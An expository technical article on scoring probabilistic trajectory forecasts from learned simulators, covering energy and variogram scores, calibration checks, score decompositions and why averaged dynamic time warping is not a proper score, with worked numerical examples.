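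Robot models show the same reversal with real data. Brunzema and colleagues trained one model architecture with different losses on recordings of a balancing unicycle robot. A teacher-forced loss gave the best median one-step CRPS, 0.248, compared with 0.411 for training on the model's own rollouts. After 100 free-running steps, however, the median final error was 0.200 for the teacher-forced model and 0.021 for the rollout-trained one. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a four-legged robot. At 368 steps, teacher-forced training had 5.9 times the error of rollout training, which had lower error on all ten held-out episodes. Even after longer training, the teacher-forced model did 1.66 times worse than a forecast that holds the last state. Teacher forcing's one-step advantage was small and held in only six of the ten episodes, so the long-horizon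 result is firmer.

### The energy score

The energy score applies the distance form of CRPS to whole paths:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares over the H steps. With one step it is CRPS. Bay, Mu and colleagues, in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, propose it for epidemic simulators, whose output is a set of whole epidemic curves.

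It is strictly proper for joint distributions with a finite mean length, and the reason follows from the one-dimensional case. The length of a vector is proportional to the average absolute size of its projections over all directions. A projection of a path is a weighted sum of its values, such as the sum of two neighbouring steps or their difference. The energy score is therefore, up to a constant, the average CRPS of every such weighted sum. Mean CRPS uses only the H directions that pick out single steps. A forecast that has the right distribution for every weighted sum must have the right joint distribution, so only the truth reaches the minimum. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, express the same fact through distances. The expected excess over the true forecast is

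E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖,

with Y and Y′ drawn from the truth. This is half the energy distance between the two distributions, which is zero only if they are the same.

Although the energy score is strictly proper, its penalty for wrong dependence can be small. For two neighbouring steps of the running example, correlated at 0.9, the expected energy score is 0.827 for the correct forecast and 0.863 for the independent one, a difference of 4%. A forecast with the right correlation but a mean that is 0.3 too high at both steps scores about the same as the independent one. The independent forecast is most wrong about the change between the two steps, for which its standard deviation is more than three times too large. But that change is a small part of the path's total variation, and the energy score measures error in the units of the path. Over 100 steps, the gap between the expected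 scores of the correct and independent forecasts shrinks to about 1%.

Pinson and Tastu (2013) drew attention to this weakness in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. For two normal variables, treating perfectly correlated values as independent raises the expected energy score by only about 7%. At a correlation of 0.8, the increase is less than 4%. They called the score far more sensitive to errors in the mean, but their comparison exaggerates the contrast because their plots covered mean errors of up to about 15 standard deviations.

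Ziel and Berk disagree with that conclusion. A score can separate two forecasts even when it changes by only a small percentage, provided the difference is large relative to its variation from one occasion to the next. They therefore judged scores by a significance test on the differences, and found that the energy score detected dependence errors comparably well. The test is the better criterion for deciding which of two forecasts is closer to the truth, though detection rates have to be measured in experiments where the true distribution is known. Pinson and Tastu's percentages still matter to anyone reading a table of energy scores, because a 1% gap between two models may reflect a serious error in how their paths move.

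Ensemble size can also hide a missing correlation. The sample formula for the energy score has the same upward bias as the one for CRPS. With ten sample paths, this bias adds 10% to the expected score, more than twice the penalty for leaving out a correlation of 0.9. Scores from ensembles of different sizes are comparable only after the m(m − 1) correction.

### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) designed the variogram score for exactly this problem, in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. It compares the observed differences between pairs of steps with the differences the forecast led one to expect:

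VS(P, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

The weights wᵢⱼ are fixed in advance and can't be negative, and the power p is usually 0.5 or 1. For two neighbouring steps of the running example with p = 1, counting the pair once, the expected score is 0.073 for the correct forecast and 0.668 for the independent one. That is a factor of nine, compared with a 4% difference under the energy score.

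Each term of the sum is the squared error of the forecast's mean for |Yᵢ − Yⱼ|ᵖ. That squared error is proper, and so is any sum of proper scores with non-negative weights, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) explains. But the score depends on the forecast only through the expected values E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ, and many distributions share them. Adding 10 to every value of every path leaves all differences unchanged, so a forecast with this large bias gets the same score as the truth. So does a forecast that shifts each sample path by its own random amount. With only two steps, even a forecast that treats them as independent can tie with the truth if its variance is 0.1 at each step, because the difference between the steps then has the correct variance of 0.2.

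Pic and colleagues report advice to give nearby pairs more weight, since dependence usually fades with distance and distant pairs add mostly noise. This advice works badly for the random walk. If only neighbouring steps get weight, it scores almost the same as the true process, because its one-step changes have variance 0.2, as do those of the true process in the long run. The error appears at longer separations. The difference between values ten steps apart has variance 2 for the random walk and 1.3 for the true process, and at fifty steps the variances are 10 and 2.

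Evaluators often report the variogram score with mean CRPS because the first depends on differences and the second on levels. Together they detect a shift common to all time steps and a wrong correlation between steps, but they still don't determine the joint distribution. Pic and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of proper scores is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is strictly proper. Adding a thousandth of the energy score to mean CRPS would make the total strictly proper and hardly change any ranking.

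For normal forecasts, CRPS can be made to depend on the correlations. *MVG-CRPS* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) uses the forecast's covariance matrix to rotate the path into uncorrelated components, applies CRPS to each one, and adds up the results. For the two neighbouring steps, the components of the correct forecast are the scaled sum and difference, with standard deviations of 1.38 and 0.32, and its expected score is 0.956. The independent forecast has the two steps themselves as its components and scores 1.128, or 18% more. The score grows linearly with large errors, as CRPS does. It is strictly proper if both the forecast and the truth are normal, but this guarantee does not cover simulators with skewed or two-peaked output.

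### Scoring a summary of the path

Often the user cares about one feature of the path, such as its total, its maximum or the number of steps spent above a threshold. The evaluator can compute that feature for every sample path and for the observed path, then apply CRPS to the results. Pic and colleagues prove that this score is proper for any feature, because the true distribution over paths determines the true distribution of the feature. It's strictly proper for the joint distribution only if the path can be recovered from the feature, which is almost never possible when the feature is a single number.

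Such features often depend on how the steps are related. In the running example, the sum of ten consecutive values has a standard deviation of 8.5 under the true process and 3.2 under the independent forecast. The expected CRPS of the sum is 4.81 for the correct forecast and 5.47 for the independent one, which is 14% worse. The larger of two neighbouring values also differs, averaging 0.18 under the true process and 0.56 under the independent forecast, because at least one of two unrelated draws is more likely to be high.

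Pic and colleagues give two examples of why these quantities matter in practice. Total rainfall over a river basin affects flood risk, and the Swiss weather service bases its heat warnings on the mean temperatures of three consecutive days. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a solar plant operator who must promise an amount of electricity for each hour of the next day and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The operator needs the distribution of total output. If the forecast doesn't account for clouds covering the plants in one area at the same time, the operator may rely on that area alone, and all of its plants may fall short at once.

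Scoring a summary of a trajectory also misses any error that leaves the summary's distribution unchanged. A simulator that draws one number with a standard deviation of 0.853 and holds it for ten steps produces flat lines, but their sum has exactly the right distribution, so they get the same CRPS on the sum as the true process. Scoring the maximum would reveal the error, because the maximum of a flat line is its level, which averages zero. Errors can also cancel in a sum. Marcotte and colleagues cite work in which CRPS-Sum, the CRPS of the sum across several series, failed to separate naive forecasts from state-of-the-art ones on real data. Scheuerer and Hamill recommend looking at several scores before drawing a conclusion, and Pic and colleagues endorse this.

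### Loss of skill with horizon

Averaging over steps also raises a difficulty unrelated to dependence. As the horizon grows, knowing current conditions helps even a perfect forecaster less and less. Climatology is the forecast that always issues the long-run distribution. In the running example it is N(0,1), with an expected CRPS of 0.564. A forecaster who knows Y(0) and the process has a forecast variance of 1 − 0.81ʰ at step h, and so an expected CRPS of 0.564 √(1 − 0.81ʰ).

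| Step | Informed forecast | Climatology | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.564 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.564 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.529 | 0.564 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.7% |

The informed forecast is 35% better than climatology on average over the first five steps, but only 2.5% better over 100 steps, because on about eighty of those steps no forecast could do noticeably better than climatology. A model that makes excellent use of the starting value therefore gets almost the same 100-step average as one that ignores it. A flaw in the long-run distribution that only slightly worsens the score at any one step can also outweigh the whole advantage when it recurs over eighty steps. If the informed forecaster's standard deviation is 50% too large from step 21 onwards, its expected CRPS rises by only about 5% at each of those steps, but its average over 100 steps is worse than climatology's.

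Reporting the score separately for each horizon avoids the mixture. Fixed weights that favour the early steps also work, and they keep the average proper as long as the evaluator chooses them before seeing the outcomes. With teacher forcing, every prediction is one step ahead, so the correct model beats climatology by 56% in CRPS, or by 0.830 nats in NLL, at step 100 just as at step 1. Teacher-forced scores therefore measure only one-step skill, however long the recording is.

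## Why a calibration check is not a proper score

A proper score ranks forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with the lower-ranked ones. Calibration checks can, because they compare a forecast's stated probabilities with how often things happened. If a forecast is calibrated, outcomes fall below its 20% quantile 20% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Passing such a check doesn't prove that a forecast is good, because climatology, which ignores current conditions, can pass as easily as the best possible forecast.

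### The checks and how to compute them

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). If the outcome really comes from F, and F is continuous, it falls below the p-quantile with probability p, so the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1. An evaluator computes one PIT value per forecast and plots a histogram, which should be flat. A rainfall forecast often gives a positive probability to exactly zero, so F jumps there. If the outcome is zero, the evaluator draws the PIT at random from within the jump.

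In the running example, the truth at each step is N(0,1). The table shows what happens when the forecast is wrong in a simple way.

| Forecast | PIT in lowest tenth | PIT in highest tenth | Histogram shape | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | flat | 90% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 26% | 26% | U | 59% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | hump | 99.9% |
| Mean 0.5 too high | 22% | 4% | slope | 86% |

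A U-shaped histogram suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in their tails. A hump suggests that they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

Coverage, in the last column, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast's central 90% interval. It equals the area of the PIT histogram between 0.05 and 0.95, so it contains less information than the full histogram. A coverage of 86% could come from a small bias or from a forecast that is slightly too narrow.

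For an ensemble, the rank histogram replaces the PIT histogram. The evaluator sorts the m members together with the outcome and records the outcome's rank, from 1 to m + 1. If the outcome is drawn from the same distribution as the members, every rank has probability 1/(m + 1). With ten members, the outcome therefore falls outside the range of even a perfect ensemble with probability 2/11.

Weather forecasters also use the spread–error ratio, which *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) defines as the ensemble's spread divided by its root-mean-square error. A ratio near 1 is consistent with calibration, and a ratio well below 1 means too little spread. Without a correction, a perfect ten-member ensemble gets about 0.95 because the average of ten draws is noisy. The ratio can also equal 1 when a forecast's errors offset each other. If a forecast of the running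 example has a mean 0.5 too high and a variance of 1.25, its spread and its error are both 1.12, so the ratio is exactly 1.

All these checks need a lot of data. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew outcomes from a normal distribution and compared five forecasts, including the true distribution. With 1,000 outcomes, only the histogram of the skewed Gumbel forecast looked clearly wrong, although a chi-square test also rejected two others. With a million outcomes, the histograms of those two also looked wrong, and the test rejected every forecast except the true one.

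### Calibration without skill

In the running example, climatology always forecasts N(0,1) for the next value, while the informed forecast uses the current value Y(t−1) to issue a normal distribution with mean 0.9 Y(t−1) and variance 0.19. Both have a uniform PIT, and their 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. But climatology's interval is 3.29 wide and the informed forecast's is 1.43 wide. The expected CRPS is 0.564 for climatology and 0.246 for the informed forecast, and the expected NLL is 1.419 for climatology and 0.589 for the informed forecast.

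Forecasts that pass the same calibration checks can still differ in sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecast distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a single confident guess is perfectly sharp even if it is wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the narrowest forecast among those that pass the calibration checks.

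They illustrated the need for this with a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, μ is drawn from N(0,1) and the outcome from N(μ,1). The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ,1), while the climatological forecaster issues N(0,2). An "unfocused" forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The last forecaster, adapted from an example in Thomas Hamill's 2001 paper *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, picks at random among a forecast centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but a variance of 1.69.

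| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All four PIT histograms look flat, even though every forecast by Hamill's forecaster is wrong. The forecast that is too high puts 21.7% of outcomes in the lowest tenth of the histogram, the one that is too low puts 3.7% there, and the one that is too wide puts 4.8%. These average 10.1%, too close to the 10% of a flat histogram to notice. The histogram pools all occasions, so it doesn't show errors that cancel across them.

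Hamill's paper warns that a U shape can mislead too. Without the wide forecast, 12.7% of outcomes from the two biased ones combined fall in each outer tenth. The spread is exactly right on every occasion and only the centre is wrong, but the histogram looks as if the forecasts had too little spread.

Further checks catch some of these cases. Gneiting and colleagues compare the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused one fail this check because their average forecast is too spread out, but climatology passes. In a time series, one can also test whether successive PIT values are independent, as they are for a correct one-step forecast. Climatology fails this test in the running example because its PIT values, converted to a normal scale, are the series itself. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, which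 the forecast does not use. In the simulation above, successive occasions are unrelated, so the test would find no dependence.

The sharpness principle also has a gap, as Gneiting and colleagues point out, because a forecast can have a flat PIT histogram and still be sharper than the true distribution. Suppose the true standard deviation alternates between 1 and 0.1. When it is 1, a forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(0,0.04), and when it is 0.1, the same mixture with its scale halved. Over both cases together the PIT is exactly uniform, yet the average forecast variance is 36% below the true one. Anyone choosing the sharpest forecast with a flat histogram would therefore pick this one over the true distributions, even though its expected CRPS is 8% worse.

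### Splitting a score into its parts

A proper score responds to calibration and sharpness together, and it's possible to separate the two afterwards. The average score splits as

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Splitting a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty requires two extra forecasts. The first is a recalibrated version of the original, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that follow it. The second is constant and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the constant one. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, which no forecaster can influence. Waghmare and Ziegel give this split for proper scores in general.

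Here it is for CRPS in the running example, with a third forecaster who has the correct one-step mean but half the correct standard deviation.

| Forecast | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.564 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 | 90% |
| Informed | 0.246 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.564 | 90% |
| Informed, overconfident | 0.266 | 0.020 | 0.318 | 0.564 | 59% |

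Calibration checks look only at the miscalibration column, which is why climatology gets full marks.

The recipe is hard to apply to real data because almost every forecast is different. If each one occurs only once, the "distribution of outcomes that follow it" is a single point, recalibration looks perfect, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) solves this by requiring that if one forecast is shifted towards higher values than another, its recalibrated version is not shifted lower than the other's. This lets similar forecasts share data and guarantees that none of the three parts is negative. The method doesn't work for NLL, because the recalibrated distributions consist of separate points and have no density.

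Arnold and colleagues applied it to forecasts of daily rainfall in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. The raw ECMWF ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated, and statistical correction improved its CRPS considerably. Scores got worse at longer horizons because discrimination fell, as should happen with a good forecast. In the running example, the informed forecast keeps its 90% coverage at every horizon while its CRPS rises towards climatology's.

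Past data can often be used to correct miscalibration, so some evaluators recalibrate all the forecasts before comparing them. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) did this for rainfall over Africa in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. After recalibration, GraphCast, an AI weather model that produces a single forecast, scored about as well as FGN, an AI model that produces ensembles, over the period both covered, although FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. Such a comparison shows how useful a forecast could be after correction, which may be quite different from how useful it is as issued.

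A forecast that is always 0.3 too high is easy to correct, but one that is too high or too low at random can't be corrected, because nothing in the forecast shows which way it is off. In a simulation in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025), a forecaster with such random biases did worse than the ideal forecaster on both miscalibration and discrimination.

### Better scores with worse calibration

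A better score does not imply better calibration, even when the score is strictly proper. The overconfident forecaster in the last table has less than half of climatology's CRPS, and its NLL is slightly lower (1.395 against 1.419). But its 90% intervals miss the outcome 41% of the time, while climatology's miss 10%.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compared forecasts of the next day's risk on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. These were forecasts of single quantities, the variance and the 1% quantile of returns, but the same distinction between calibration and score applies. For the variance, a model that uses price movements within the day had a better score (1.775) than GARCH, a standard model (2.522). The calibration test rejected the better model (p = 0.001) but did not reject GARCH (p = 0.991). The better model's miscalibration was only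 0.034, while its advantage in discrimination was 0.781.

For the 1% quantile, the only method that passed the calibration test also had the worst score. It takes the quantile of the past 250 trading days, so it reacts slowly when a crisis begins. Dimitriadis and Puke argue that banking rules which test only calibration may therefore reject the best risk models and accept this one. Their argument about the ranking is convincing, but a regulator has a separate reason to care about calibration. A bank that holds capital against a 1% loss needs that loss to be exceeded about 1% of the time, however well its forecasts discriminate.

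A model trained on a proper score can still be poorly calibrated. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, a model trained on CRPS had better-calibrated ensembles overall than a diffusion model, but its ensembles still had too little spread for rainfall and radar reflectivity, the variables that mattered most. The best-scoring of the driving simulators discussed later has a coverage of only 42%.

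An evaluator needs both a proper score and a calibration check. The score shows which forecast is better on average for a particular kind of loss, and the calibration check shows whether a user can take a forecast's probabilities at face value.

### Overlapping forecasts

One complication with trajectories is that overlapping forecasts provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent forecasts. If a forecaster issues a ten-step forecast at every step, consecutive forecasts share nine of the ten disturbances that occur between forecast and outcome, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Gneiting and colleagues note that the PIT values of ideal k-step forecasts can be dependent when they are up to k − 1 steps apart.

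In the running example, the errors of perfect ten-step forecasts have a correlation of 0.87 between neighbouring issue times and are uncorrelated only when the issue times are at least ten steps apart. A thousand of these forecasts are about as useful for detecting bias as 110 independent ones. A standard uniformity test that treats the thousand values as independent will often reject a perfect forecaster. Hamill advises using samples far enough apart in time and space to count as independent, which here means every tenth forecast. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) instead describes a way to filter out the correlations and applies it to temperature and wind forecasts at 90 US weather stations.

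### Coverage of the whole path

The 90% intervals for individual steps usually contain the whole path less than 90% of the time. In the running example, the correct 90% interval at each step runs from −1.645 to 1.645. The chance that the whole path stays inside it is about 67% over ten steps and about 4% over a hundred. If the steps were independent, the chances would be 35% and 0.003%.

Someone who needs the whole path to stay within limits, such as a reservoir operator, therefore needs a wider band. With an ensemble of paths, one can widen the band until 90% of the paths lie entirely inside it. Without an ensemble, 99% intervals at each of ten steps are enough, because the chance of leaving the band at least once is then at most ten times 1%, or 10%.

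Whole-path coverage can also reveal errors that step-by-step coverage can't. The independent forecast from earlier sections has perfect coverage at every step, but it predicts that a ten-step path will stay inside the band 35% of the time, while the real process does so 67% of the time.

Charts add to the confusion by joining the quantiles of separate steps. In an artificial ten-day forecast of river flow from ECMWF, the eleven members agree on the total volume of water but disagree about the day of the peak. Joining the daily quantiles into eleven lines gives the opposite impression, because the lines agree on the day but differ widely in volume. The daily CRPS is identical for both sets of lines, but the CRPS of total flow is 127 for the real members and 438 for the quantile lines.

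### Ranking whole paths

A rank histogram for paths requires an ordering of paths, and there is no natural one. The usual approach is to reduce each path to a number and rank the numbers. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared four reductions on ten-step paths, using the AR(1) experiment in which the ensembles had correct marginals but wrong correlations. All four detected the wrong correlations, but their histograms had different shapes.

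One reduction averages the path's ranks at the separate steps. When the ensemble's correlations faded too fast, this gave a U-shaped rank histogram. (The chapter labels that case "too strong correlation", but by its own formula the correlation was too weak.) Ordering paths by their sum in the running example shows why. The independent forecast makes the ten-step sum far too narrow, so about 32% of observed paths land in each outer tenth of the histogram. But a forecast that is too narrow at every step also gives a U shape, so the histogram can't distinguish the two errors. Positive and negative biases at different steps can also cancel.

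Another reduction counts how many other paths lie below a given path at every step. It failed to detect forecasts that were too wide or too narrow when the ten steps were independent. The chance that one such path lies below another at all ten steps is 1 in 1,024, so nearly all paths tie, and breaking the ties at random flattens the histogram. It makes sense to check each step's calibration first and then apply several reductions, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend.

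### Calibration as a rollout gets longer

A perfect forecast loses skill with the horizon but stays calibrated, so if calibration gets worse with the horizon, the cause is an error in the model. The random walk with noise variance 0.2 is calibrated at one step but not at longer horizons. Over the long run, its one-step forecasts of the running example have a uniform PIT, because the change from one step to the next has variance 0.2. When it runs freely, its 90% intervals cover 96% of outcomes at step 10 and 99.98% at step 50. A histogram of the one-step PIT values would not show the error. A test of whether successive values are independent could find it, but only with thousands of steps, because neighbouring one-step errors have a correlation of just −0.05.

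Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in hospital data in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*. Their model compresses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results into an internal state and predicts that state forward in six-hour steps, given the treatments. Separate classifiers estimate the probability of outcomes such as sepsis from the predicted state. The team rescaled those probabilities on validation data, then measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of similar predictions, on test patients. The error generally increased as rollouts lengthened from one step to ten (60 hours), although the predicted probabilities stayed broadly in line with the observed frequencies.

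This is only indirect evidence about the model's paths, because it measures the classifiers' probabilities. As with every calibration check, a forecast can also do well on this measure without distinguishing between patients. About 4.8% of patients in the main dataset developed sepsis, so a forecast of 4.8% for every patient would have a calibration error close to zero at any depth.

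## What dynamic time warping measures and why it is not a proper score

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two paths after locally stretching or compressing time, so it is useful for checking whether they have the same shape. However, the average DTW distance over an ensemble is not a proper score for the forecast distribution.

### How the algorithm works

DTW comes from speech recognition. When someone says a word more slowly, some sounds lengthen much more than others, so speeding up the whole recording evenly doesn't line up the sounds. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, let the time axis stretch unevenly and measured the distance that remained after the best alignment. Their program identified a word by finding the stored recording at the smallest distance from it.

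Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two paths, x with m steps and y with n steps. A warping path is a list of matched pairs of steps (i, j) that starts at (1, 1), ends at (m, n), and at each move advances one step in x, in y, or in both. Every step therefore has at least one match and can have several, but the order of events never reverses. Each warping path has a total, the sum of c(xᵢ, yⱼ) over its pairs, where c is usually the absolute or squared difference. DTW is the smallest total over all warping paths.

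Two ten-step paths have about 1.5 million possible warping paths, but a table of 100 cells is enough to find the best one. Let D(i, j) be the smallest cost of aligning the first i steps of x with the first j steps of y. The pair before (i, j) must be one of three neighbours, so

D(i, j) = c(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i−1, j−1), D(i, j−1)}.

The calculation starts from D(1, 1) = c(x₁, y₁) and treats cells outside the table as infinite. The last cell contains the DTW value. The example below uses absolute costs, with a forecast of (0, 0, 3, 0) and an observed path of (0, 3, 1, 0).

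| | Observed 0 | Observed 3 | Observed 1 | Observed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Forecast 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Forecast 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Forecast 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the forecast 3 equals the observed 3, and the smallest neighbouring value is the 0 diagonally above, so the cell is 0. The last cell gives a DTW of 1. Tracing the minima backwards gives the warping path (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (4,4), which matches the two peaks although they are one step apart. Without warping, the absolute errors sum to 5.

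### The double penalty

The case for DTW is that step-by-step error measures exaggerate small timing mistakes. Suppose the observed path is zero except for a peak of 1 at step 5, and the forecast has the same peak at step 6. The squared error is 2, with 1 from the missed peak at step 5 and 1 from the false alarm at step 6. A flat forecast of zero has a squared error of only 1, even though it has no peak. DTW gives the late peak a distance of 0 and the flat forecast a distance of 1.

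Forecasters of household electricity use often meet this problem because demand is spiky. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes how a flat forecast can beat a better-informed one whose peak has the right size and duration but comes half an hour early. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they predict a storm in slightly the wrong place. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) points out that training on squared error makes this worse, because it rewards models for smoothing away whatever they can't predict. If the forecast and target have the same mean, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the target, the expected squared error is 1 + σ² − 2ρσ. This is smallest when σ = ρ, so a model whose correlation with the target is 0.5 minimizes its error by making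 its fluctuations half as large as the target's.

Forecasts with the same mean squared error can differ in how useful they are. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (Le Guen and Thome, 2021) illustrates this with three forecasts of a sudden drop that have equal mean squared error: one misses the drop, one predicts it slightly late, and one predicts it on time but with the wrong size. An operator who has to prepare for the drop would much prefer either of the last two. *BrainDyn* (Viswanath, Ketonis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for reporting DTW beside squared and absolute error when forecasting brain activity.

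Part of the double penalty, however, comes from requiring a single path. Suppose the peak is equally likely to come at step 5 or step 6. A forecaster who always names step 5 has an absolute error of 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1, the same as the flat forecast. A forecaster who gives each of the two steps a 50% chance of the peak has a total CRPS of 0.5. So a forecast that honestly states its uncertainty about the timing beats the flat one under a proper score. But step-by-step CRPS can't give partial credit to a confident forecast that is slightly late. The total is 2 whether the peak comes one step late or fifty steps late.

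### What DTW does not detect

DTW, by contrast, can ignore a timing error entirely. If two seven-step paths are zero except for a spike of 1, at step 3 in one path and step 5 in the other, DTW can match the spikes to each other and the zeros to zeros, so the distance between the paths is 0. The distance stays 0 however far the spike moves, as long as each path has at least one zero on either side of it.

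Suppose the spike falls at step 3 or step 5 with equal probability. One forecaster knows which it will be, and another guesses. Every path either forecaster issues has a DTW distance of 0 from the observed path, so no average of DTW values can distinguish the two, even though the second forecast may be useless to someone deciding when to start a backup generator.

DTW can ignore the duration of an event in the same way. The path (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a DTW of 0 from (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), although the second peak lasts three times as long. A distance in geometry should be zero only between identical objects, and going through a third object should never be a shortcut (the triangle inequality). *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (Jain, 2018) notes that DTW has neither property. *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019) explains that DTW keeps only two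 standard properties of a distance, which are that it is never negative and gives the same result in both directions.

DTW is also inconsistent in how it treats duration. The sequences (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 2, 2, 2) all have a DTW distance of 0 from one another, but their distances from (0, 1) are 1, 2 and 3. Extra time at a level adds nothing to the distance if the other path reaches that level, but every extra step adds to it if the other path doesn't.

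Because DTW is insensitive to timing, a one-step-ahead forecast can score well by repeating the latest observation. Plotted as a series, this forecast is the observed path shifted one step to the right. DTW shifts it back, leaving mismatches only at the two ends. In the running example, the forecast's absolute errors add up to about 36 over 100 steps, but its DTW averages at most 0.71 however long the series is. A near-zero DTW in teacher-forced evaluation may therefore come from a model that only copies its latest input.

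### Averaging DTW over an ensemble

Evaluators often compute DTW between each sample path and the observed path and average the results. This average is not a proper score. Suppose the true path is constant over time, at +1 or −1 with equal chance. A sample path drawn from this distribution matches the observed path half of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise, so its squared distance per step is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. A flat line at 0 never occurs, but it scores 1 per step, which is better than the true distribution's average.

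With absolute costs, the two forecasts tie in this example at 1 per step. But if the constant level follows N(0,1), the flat line again scores better, at 0.80 per step against 1.13 for the other forecast. For constant paths like these, averaged DTW per step is the distance term of CRPS without the spread term that makes CRPS proper.

When a forecast mixes several paths, its averaged DTW is the weighted average of the paths' individual scores, so no mixture can beat its best path. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by putting all probability on the path with the smallest expected DTW from the outcome. The same holds for any other distance between two paths that evaluators average in this way.

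Averaging the ensemble into one path before computing DTW can also make a correct ensemble score no better than a flat line. If the spike falls at step 3 or step 5, the mean of a correct ensemble has two bumps of height 0.5. With absolute differences, the mean's DTW distance from the observed path is 1, the same as a flat line's, although every ensemble member has a distance of 0.

Scoring a single path is proper if the evaluator chooses the path with the smallest expected DTW under the forecast distribution. If the forecast is the true distribution, then by construction no other path has a smaller expected DTW from the outcome. However, this path is hard to find. Marteau (2015), in *Times series averaging from a probabilistic interpretation of time-elastic kernel*, explains that the work of an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of series, so researchers rely on approximate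 methods. The score also depends only on that path. In the ±1 example with squared costs, the best path is the flat line at 0, so a forecaster who is certain of 0 ties with one who issues the true distribution.

### Best-of-N DTW

Another option is best-of-N DTW, which scores only the sample path closest to the observed one. It doesn't penalise the other N − 1 paths, so it favours ensembles that cover many possibilities over ensembles with the right probabilities.

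Suppose the path is constant at 0 with probability 80%, and at +1 or −1 with probability 10% each. With 20 sample paths from the true distribution, the expected best-of-20 DTW with absolute costs is 0.024 per step, because the ensemble sometimes contains no path at the level that occurs. A forecast that gives each level a probability of one third scores 0.0003, about 80 times better. Most of the 20 paths from the true distribution repeat the common case, and repeats don't improve the score. The ranking also depends on N. With only three sample paths, the true distribution scores better than the uniform forecast (0.15 against 0.30). Because DTW ignores much of the timing, a wide ensemble needs only one path with roughly the right shape to score well.

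Some evaluators reverse the direction of the search when they have many true paths. *CT-OT Flow* (2025) finds the closest true path to each simulated path and averages those distances, so in the ±1 example a simulator that always produces +1 scores 0, as good as the truth. *Continuous Locomotive Crowd Behavior Generation* (2025) averages the two directions, which penalizes a missing type of path, and adds a separate measure of diversity. But with large samples, a simulator that produces +1 on 99% of runs has a DTW of 0 in both directions.

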